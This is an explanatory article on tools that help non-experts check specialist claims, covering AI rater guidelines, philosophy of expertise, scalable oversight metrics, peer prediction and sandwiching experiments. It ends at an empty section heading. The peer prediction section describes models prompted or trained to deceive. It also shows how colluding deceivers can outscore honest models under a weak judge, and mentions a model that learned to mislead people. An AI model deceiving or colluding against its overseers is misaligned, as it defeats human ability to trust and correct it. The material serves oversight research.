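# Tools that help non-experts verify specialist technical claims

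## Why is a technical claim hard to check from outside the field?

Many decisions depend on technical claims that the person deciding isn't trained to assess. A regulator reads a manufacturer's case that a reactor valve will hold, an analyst has to say whether a company's new battery chemistry works, and jurors must choose which of two contradictory toxicologists to believe. Researchers have proposed aids for people in this position, from rules for judging an expert's credentials to software that checks a proof line by line.

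The contractors who rate AI systems' answers face this problem daily. One who works on Google's Gemini chatbot had to check two answers, one in astrophysics and one in mathematics, subjects of which he said he had "no knowledge". Varsha Bansal reported his case in a September 2025 Guardian article, which casilli.fr reprints in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Another rater, the writer Rebecca Jackson-Artis, found herself entering details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer.

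Under Google's older guidelines, raters were to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 the wording changed to "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Raters were now to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google responded that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly change its algorithms. A person with no knowledge of physics can indeed tell whether an answer is well laid out, but the man with the astrophysics question had instructions to check whether it was true.

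### What a non-expert lacks

A non-expert overseer, someone who must accept or reject a technical claim without training in its field, may lack the facts, be unable to follow the reasoning, or have no sense of what is missing. A tool that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

The rater checking the bladder cancer answer may not know which drugs oncologists use, though a search engine can largely fix that. She may also be unable to follow the reasoning. If the answer argues that a patient's weak kidneys rule out cisplatin, a standard drug for the disease, she could look up every word and still not know whether the conclusion follows. If the answer instead recommends cisplatin and never mentions kidneys, it may contain no false sentence for her to catch. An oncologist would notice the gap, because oncologists know what such an answer should contain. Omissions are probably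 the hardest problem for a non-expert to overcome, because nothing in the text prompts a search.

### When is checking easier than producing?

Checking a technical claim is often easy, though not always. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Businesses and governments buy expert work every day that nobody on their own staff could do. This may be because recognising good work takes less skill than producing it. If so, an overseer can safely use experts, or AI systems, far more capable than herself.

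Some technical claims are easy to check because anyone can see the outcome. Nobody needs an engineering degree to see that a rocket has landed. The quality of other work is harder to see. A shop owner who commissions an app to keep track of customers will notice if it is slow, but cannot tell when hiring which programmer is competent, and may never learn how much better the app would have been with a better programmer. Medicine is even harder to judge, because patients often feel better after a placebo. They rely for protection largely on other doctors, who have some idea of what should and should not work, and on the fact that most treatment is standardised. A good deal of successful outsourcing may depend on safeguards like these much more than on the buyer's own ability to check.

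A good test can reveal quality that a non-expert couldn't otherwise judge. Vaccines are hard to design, but a controlled trial can show whether one works by comparing how many people fell ill in each group. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could have offered any sum for a vaccine and would still have had no standard way to tell a real one from a fake. Hiring a second expert to devise the test doesn't solve the problem unless the buyer can tell a good test from a bad one.

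Timing also limits what can be checked. Spectators can wait to see whether the rocket lands, but a regulator has to rule before the launch. The form of the claim matters too. One example is enough to prove that a bridge design has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires checking every place where a flaw could be. Most safety claims take this second form, in which a missing consideration does the most damage.

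### Two measurements of the gap

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that Rein and colleagues built in late 2023, was used to measure how much training in a field helps. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later identified themselves.

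With half an hour of searching, the outsiders therefore scored about nine points better than they would have by guessing. This suggests that most of what they lacked was something other than access to facts. But GPQA's questions were chosen to resist searching, and the gap between outsiders and experts may well be narrower on ordinary technical questions. GPQA also tests how well people answer questions themselves, whereas an overseer usually has to judge someone else's proposed answer, along with reasons that may help or mislead her.

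GPQA is no longer a useful test of AI systems. The best model scored 39% when the set was new, and within roughly a year frontier models had passed the expert range, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). On 1 September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard was 95.45%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard because scores had saturated. That score covers only the 198 "Diamond" questions, which expert validators got right and most non-experts got wrong, so it is not exactly comparable with the experts' 65% on the full set. An outsider can now get the right answer to nearly all of these questions by asking the model, but she cannot tell which nine or so of the 198 it gets wrong.

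*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller study in which nine students of computational linguistics and ten people with a background in biology or medicine checked ten medical claims from Twitter. Everyone searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, with intermediate grades for partial evidence. The study measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The participants with biomedical training agreed with one another no better than the students did (κ = 0.22 against 0.24). The two groups' majority verdicts matched on eight of the ten claims (κ = 0.65). On the other two, the trained group found support and the students found nothing.

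This does not show that training hardly matters, because the study had no answer key and so measured agreement, not who was right. It tested only ten claims, which the authors acknowledge is very few. The majority in each group refuted none of them, so it is unclear whether lay people would catch a false medical claim. The students were also more likely to cite the same article for opposite verdicts, and the authors suspect that interpreting the evidence correctly may take biomedical expertise. The most likely reason for the contrast with GPQA is that matching a short claim such as "this drug treats that disease" to a published abstract is mostly a search for facts.

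In the same study, two experienced annotators with no formal medical training researched 1,448 claims and found no usable evidence for 447 of them. For 54% of those claims, they said they could not judge whether they had missed evidence that existed. Wührl and colleagues give no figure for medically trained searchers, who might have struggled as well.

### Scalable oversight and its measures

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements, so a rater's inability to judge a claim is also a problem for training. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not assess unaided. The definition in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes work that has become too difficult or too costly for human experts to verify directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) adds that we should expect the methods to keep working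 with highly capable models. Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean merely handling many cases.

People most want help from AI where expert human judgement is unreliable or hard to come by, yet they need human judgement to know whether the help is any good. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) calls this a potential dependency trap. Experiments that try to escape this trap include sandwiching and debate. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts then score the result. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, gives the verdict.

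The obvious measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a trusted reference answer. Accuracy means little without a comparison, and the most important one is the deference baseline, which is the accuracy a judge would get by always accepting the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test oversight methods against this baseline. People using a method that scores below it would be right more often if they accepted every answer without checking.

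Two further measures are over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's answer or argument when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system but follow it anyway because they have no alternative, so a trust questionnaire does not measure how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

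The invented figures below show why all of these are necessary. An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and accepts or rejects it, first without help and then with an aid such as a written explanation.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48 | 12 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
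| Person with the aid | 68 | 4 | 72% | 15% | 80% |
| Always accept the AI | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The aid raises the person's accuracy by twelve points, and a study that measured only that gain would report a success. But she is still eight points less accurate than someone who accepts every answer, and she catches only four of the AI's errors, down from twelve, because the explanation made her more likely to agree with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of this danger, noting that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there. Total accuracy doesn't show this change because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, the same gain in team accuracy can come from taking correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

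The arithmetic generalises. Write p for the AI's accuracy, u for the judge's rate of under-reliance and o for the rate of over-reliance. On yes-or-no questions the judge's accuracy is

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o),

and it beats the deference baseline p only if (1 − p)(1 − o) is greater than pu. In words, the judge must catch more wrong answers than she throws away right ones. As the AI improves this gets very demanding. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a judge who catches half of its errors falls below the baseline once she rejects more than about 2.6% of its correct answers.

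Published rates of over-reliance need careful comparison because researchers use different denominators. The table divides by every wrong answer the AI gave. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts over-reliance only when a team started with the right answer and switched to follow bad advice. That happened 1.7% of the time, while teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from good advice. These figures don't cover non-experts who had no correct answer to abandon, which is the usual case for an overseer.

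Complementarity, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, is not the normal result. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which combinations of human and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Where the AI was the stronger partner, adding the human usually lowered accuracy. The studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone did not show the average loss, so the pattern may be weaker with newer systems.

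Checking is still possible, and combining human and AI judgments can make it more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The average rater was right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict on all but the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and used the human raters' majority vote for those. On those sentences the humans scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%, and accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. Showing the raters evidence the AI had gathered raised it to 91.3%. The method depends on the AI being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong.

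Results across a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, attempts at deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. They got partly different items wrong, so a method that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Nobody has such a method, and the automatic rules that the researchers tried for choosing between human and AI answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source. When raters saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, they were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, against 36.7% for raters without help. On the items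 that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of raters without help. The comparison is observational, so the aid may not account for the whole difference, but the direction is the same as in the invented table.

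## Can a layperson judge the expert instead of the claim?

A juror who can't work out whether a solvent caused a plaintiff's illness may still be able to tell which of two toxicologists to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described this as the problem of a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about their field, or doesn't trust her opinions enough to use them, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asked whether she could still have good reasons for believing one expert over the other.

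Goldman was responding to John Hardwig, who argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is sometimes rational for a layperson to refuse to think for herself, because the expert is better placed to judge. Hardwig later called such trust at least partly blind. Goldman accepts that a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons, but argues that she may have her own grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's.

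### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five places where a novice might find such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of competence, interests and biases, and track records.

A juror can rarely assess an expert's arguments directly, because most of what an expert says in support of a technical claim is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check it from her own knowledge. She can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one toxicologist answers every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as a weak sign, since a coached witness can also be quick and fluent. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks it is even weaker, and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts unless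 the experts can debate too. The juror may therefore notice when someone has no answers, but she can't reliably tell when someone has rehearsed bad ones.

Credentials show that other experts once judged a person competent in a field's methods and basic facts, which is enough to rule out many impostors. In long-running disputes, though, both sides tend to have excellent credentials. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaigners casting doubt on mainstream science.

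Financial interests are often easier for an outsider to discover, and some software now searches for them automatically. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to trust a company's report less, but it doesn't prove that the reports were wrong, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Knowing about interests helps a novice least when both sides have them. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and many scientists' salaries do depend on them. Levy does not think the pressures on the two sides are equal, but he doubts that an outsider can weigh them. If a whole field shares a bias, no expert in it will stand out as biased.

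Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2001 could only guess whether it was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, and there were many ways to get them wrong, she very probably knows something the novice doesn't. The novice can then extend some trust to people this expert has trained or vouched for.

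Track records have limits too. A juror can't collect them during a trial. Levy notes that if a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. He also argues that a record clear enough to settle a dispute has usually settled it already. In the disputes that remain, the experts disagree about what counts as success, as epidemiologists and economists did over COVID lockdowns.

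### Anderson's checks and Levy's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic, arguing in 2011 that anyone with a high-school education and web access can assess scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes. She proposes that a layperson check a scientist's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", which is roughly a willingness to answer to critics and evidence. The layperson then checks whether the scientists who meet these criteria agree, and suspends judgement if they don't.

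Anderson ranks expertise from lowest to highest, starting with laypeople, then people with science degrees, people with doctorates in other fields, active researchers in the field and, at the top, its recognised leaders. Signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, fabricated data and funding from someone with a stake in the answer. A responsible scientist submits work to peer review, shares data and responds to objections. In one of Anderson's examples, a man who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossil whales whose hind limbs gradually disappear and whose nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats his claim, and a listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

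Other checks on the list are much harder, such as spotting fabricated data, which few people leave school able to do. Anderson suggests checking surveys and meta-analyses for a consensus, but Levy points out that meta-analyses often miss unsuccessful studies that nobody published. Anderson's ladder also ranks individuals, while the public often hears from institutions. In 2015, after Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority had approved trials of Ebola vaccines, the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that one of the trials was unsafe. Most Ghanaians heard about the dispute from newspapers and radio, and had no practical way to rank the two bodies. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

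Levy's main objection to both Goldman and Anderson is that using their criteria in a live dispute takes expertise the novice lacks. He compares this to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement on a question in another. If a virologist is unreliable on the economics of lockdowns, a novice trying to judge which economist is right will hardly do better. On Levy's view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will therefore be impressed by the wrong credentials, so the criteria don't help the people who most need them. He would give up on the novice's problem and work on helping people place their trust better.

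This seems right about climate change, where one side has worked hard to look like the other. It is less convincing for more ordinary cases, such as a regulator choosing between a consultant with a good public forecasting record and one who has never made a forecast. Levy himself accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony. Experts could also make Anderson's checks easier by publishing their funding, track record and the relevant consensus statements for journalists to verify.

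### When does agreement count for little?

Counting experts looks simpler than any of this. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposes that courts stop asking whether X causes Y and instead ask whether the relevant experts believe it does. He thinks laypeople can answer the second question reliably. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, discusses Cheng's proposal and would have judges use this reasoning earlier, when they decide which experts may testify.

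How much a consensus proves depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose a juror initially thinks a solvent is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A toxicologist calls harmful solvents harmful 80% of the time and harmless ones harmful 20% of the time. If she says this one is harmful, the odds that it is go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80% probability. If a second, equally reliable toxicologist runs separate tests and agrees, the odds multiply by four again, to 16:1 (94%). If five such toxicologists agree after separate tests, the odds reach 1,024:1 (99.9%).

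Now suppose that the other four have only read the first one's report, and that each endorses such reports 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. In general, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first is right) ÷ P(second agrees | first is wrong).

A follower who endorses 90% of reports, whether correct or incorrect, multiplies the juror's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the juror should still be 80% confident even though five toxicologists agree. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Endorsement from a more careful reader, who endorses 90% of correct reports but only 60% of incorrect ones, would multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the juror's confidence to 86%.

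A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If ten toxicologists repeat one report that a solvent is harmful, and three who tested it separately say it is harmless, the odds of harm are 4:64, or a probability of about 6%. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of judges.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless she had evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, even when they haven't copied one another. Levy adds that some dependence is normal and healthy. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it, and many papers have hundreds of authors who can't check one another's work. The outsider has to judge whether the dependence is excessive, which Levy thinks takes detailed knowledge of the field.

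Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One plausible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow. Her endorsement is some evidence that the first toxicologist is reliable, even though it adds no new test of the solvent. Dellsén argues that a little dissent from a consensus theory can give laypeople more reason to believe it, presumably because dissent suggests that the other experts were free to disagree.

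### Peer prediction: scoring a source without knowing the answer

Peer prediction replaces the novice's impression of a source with a score. Researchers developed it to get honest answers from groups of people when nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to AI models.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A judge, which can be a much smaller model, does not rate the answers as right or wrong. It estimates how probable one participant's answer (the target's) was, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer (the source's). The source scores

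log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The source gains points if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict, and loses points if it makes that answer harder to predict. Every participant takes both roles, and its score is the sum of the points it earns as a source.

In the paper's example, models called Eve, Ruth and Grace answer a multiple-choice question about the law of evidence. When the judge reads the answer from Eve, the deceptive model, the judge's log-probability for Grace's answer falls from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4 points. The final scores are −16.7 for Eve, 33.8 for Grace and 34.9 for Ruth. Grace and Ruth score almost the same even though they chose different options, so at most one of them can be right.

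A yes-or-no question shows why honest answers score higher than false or empty ones. Suppose two participants are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge given these figures starts at 50% for the target's answer and moves to 68% for "yes" once the source has answered yes. Using natural logarithms, an honest source gains about 0.31 when the target agrees and loses about 0.45 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.07. A source that always reports the opposite of what it believes averages −0.21, and one that always answers yes averages −0.07.

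Qiu and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the participants and the judge have the same beliefs about how everyone's answers relate to one another. If all the others are honest, no participant can expect to gain by misreporting, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. This is because disguising an answer cannot add information about the other answers. Real models don't share all their beliefs, so a second theorem drops that assumption. It shows that honesty is still approximately the best policy if there are enough participants and judges, and if their beliefs are drawn independently from one population and don't differ too much.

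In the main deception experiments, the researchers prompted some copies of a model to deceive and others to be honest, and tested how well the scores told them apart. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters and the judges 135 million to 7 billion. When a judge simply graded the answers, it did worse than random guessing at identifying deceivers 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the judge, and tended to work better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can largely work out the answer alone, while a weak judge relies more on the source, so a misleading source makes the weak judge's predictions worse and the source loses more points.

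The trend is uneven. With a 360-million-parameter judge and 3-billion-parameter participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and 7-billion-parameter participants, it did so on only 44%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The scores can also be used to train models. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive. In the most heavily trained version, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 34.2%. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores from the 135-million-parameter judge. Accuracy rose to 43.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

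### Shared errors and collusion

In these theorems, an honest participant is one that reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true, so shared errors are a serious problem. If the two participants in the yes-or-no example had both copied one source, and the judge had learned that they always agree, each would average a score of 0.69 instead of 0.07, even if the source was wrong. Goldman's calculation gives a non-discriminating reflector no weight, whereas peer prediction gives it about ten times the score of an independent witness. AI models that learned from much the same text may well share such errors.

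The scores are a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with the best judge, which had half a billion parameters, and negative with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges. Qiu and colleagues partly attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. Across whole subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was higher in mathematics, at 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

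Collusion is the other weak point, because the theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone. If every participant swapped yes and no, and the judge had learned to expect it, the participants' answers would predict one another exactly as well as honest ones. In a test with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored the deceivers higher than the honest models once deceivers made up half the group. A 360-million-parameter judge still scored the honest models higher with two deceivers, but gave mixed results with three.

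Similarity within a majority does not fully explain the method's success, because it also worked on three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and on a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. But none of these experiments tested participants trained to coordinate against the scoring rule, which an overseer of capable models would most need to worry about.

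### Asking each expert only what is wrong

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a way to use experts' judgements even when they can't give the full answer. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not cardiovascular. The method combines many such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right on questions that no single expert could answer.

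Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in her field. A yes gives the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. They then look at the questions with a ruled-out option and calculate q, the share on which the AI chose something else. The estimate of its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

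The formula corrects for wrong answers that happen to avoid the ruled-out option. A correct AI never chooses that option, but a wrong one chooses it only once in K − 1 times, so each such choice implies about K − 1 errors. If the AI chooses the ruled-out option on 20 of 300 four-option questions, that implies about 60 errors, or 80% accuracy. The formula gives the same result, since q is 280/300 and 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80.

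Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the correct answer, so the method needs more judgements. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time. On GPQA, accuracy estimates from 120 rejections averaged 59.2%, close to the 59.5% measured with the full answer key, but the standard deviation of a single estimate was 9.4 points. Yin and colleagues get steadier results by adding a small number of known correct answers.

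However, they generated the rejections from answer keys instead of asking specialists. Real specialists would make mistakes, which the formula magnifies. If specialists wrongly ruled out the correct answer on five of the 300 questions, and the AI had given that answer each time, the estimate would fall from 80% to 75%. With 16 options, five such mistakes would lower it by 25 points.

The result estimates the deference baseline, so it doesn't show whether an overseer should accept a particular answer. It also depends on the correct answer being among the options. If a disease falls outside every specialist's field, they will all truthfully answer no. On four-option questions of that kind, an AI that was wrong every time would still appear to be right 25% of the time.

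## Does questioning an AI system help a non-expert catch its errors?

Anyone can question a chatbot about toxicology for as long as they like, whereas a juror can only watch lawyers question a toxicologist. A user can ask the chatbot to define every term, clear the conversation and ask again, or have it argue the other side. If its answers contradict one another, the user has a reason to doubt it, even without training in toxicology. Researchers have tested how well this works, starting with an experimental design called sandwiching.

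### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had learned enough from medical text to probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less expertise than the model could get its best advice, and how they could recognize it.

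Researchers first choose a task on which the model does better than one group of people, such as members of the public, but worse than another, such as doctors. The non-experts then try to get reliable advice from the model, by questioning it or training it further, without help from doctors or medical books. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the doctors score the result, ideally by comparing it with what the model does under the doctors' own supervision. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers change the method and try again. They eventually want a method dependable enough to use without the doctors' score.

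Experts stay out until the end because the experiment simulates a future in which no human can check the model's work. Cotra thought that a method that worked on several tasks and for people at several skill levels would have a good chance of still working once models surpassed the best experts. A commenter on her post was less hopeful, arguing that people who hire lawyers have faced the same problem for centuries, yet business owners who know the law still usually get much better contracts than those who don't.

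The design also needs experts who are better than the model, and they are now hard to find for exam-style questions such as GPQA. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies a more recent version to software design, where the non-expert wants a program built but can't fully specify it or check the result.

### The first experiment

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic first tried sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified it by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of the experts.

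One task used four-option exam questions, from high-school to professional level. The other asked about a short story of about 5,000 words. The model had the full text, but participants had only five minutes to consult it. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different ones without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
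| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person and model together | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than they would have by simply accepting its answers, even when the researchers prompted the model as well as they could. This is a clear case of complementarity, in which a person and a model do better together than either does alone.

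Participants attributed much of the result to how they questioned the model. Some asked for specific facts and definitions before raising the main question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, to see whether the model was consistent. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text. But the model readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, so a confused questioner could lead it to agree with her.

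The experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant on each task, who scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, although they hardly improved over time. They also became too confident. The group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those 84.

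### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer questioning was not associated with better answers. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended up wrong sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

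That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating anything. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. The pair scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%, which is 7.5 points better than the model alone. In general, if she knows a share k of the answers and the model's accuracy is p, the gain over the model is

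k(1 − p).

With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person adds only 1.5 points. She also adds less if the questions she knows tend to be ones the model gets right anyway, and she adds nothing if she knows none of the answers.

The 2022 results on exam questions fit this rule well. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by answering what they know and guessing the rest must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer on the others to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, the pair should score 75.6%. The actual score was 75.4%. The match is probably partly luck, because people and models often find the same questions hard. That overlap would lower the predicted score and leave some room for skilful questioning to have raised the actual one. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also weak evidence, since people ask more about questions they find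 difficult.

On the reading task, by contrast, the same calculation predicts about 72%, nearly five points below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its accuracy on this task. Questioning seems to have added more here, possibly because few participants could have known the answers beforehand, but they could check the model's quotations against the story.

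Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, tested a similar rule on medical students who discussed paediatrics questions with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Student and model answered separately, talked, and answered again. On the questions the students chose to discuss, the better partner in each pair, usually the model, scored 76.8% before the conversation. The researchers calculated that this partner would gain 8.0 points by taking the other's answer at the confidence levels where the other was more often right. The actual gain after the conversation was 5.9 points. Discussion helped, but deferring to the other partner at the right times could explain the whole gain. These students also knew a good deal of medicine, yet one of them gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one and became more confident.

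### Questioning without any knowledge of the field

The rater with the astrophysics question had no answers of his own to contribute. Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments around people in roughly his position, focusing particularly on two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it, as when a woman takes the dose a chatbot recommends without reading the packet. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief, as when she reads the packet but notices only the lines that agree with the chatbot.

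In Study 1, 192 people recruited through the website Prolific each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then gave new probabilities. They could not search the web. The instructions taught them the questioning techniques from the 2022 experiment and told them that the model was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so the deference baseline was 75%. Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

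Questioning the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by simply accepting its answers. Those who had not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below that baseline. Those who had read them scored 73%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

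Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the chat without later contradicting it. Another 12 had nothing to do with good questioning, including four in which participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both.

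The overall figures imply that participants also got wrong about 18% of the questions the model had answered correctly. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they lost about 100 correct answers this way and gained only 72 by correcting its errors.

The two-sided arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, where participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not. They were also less easily swayed in general. The odds they gave the model's answer typically rose 2.9-fold by the end of the chat, compared with 5-fold for the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it is the most encouraging result in either study. However, the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate overall, probably because the model was right three times out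 of four, so trusting it usually led to the right answer.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

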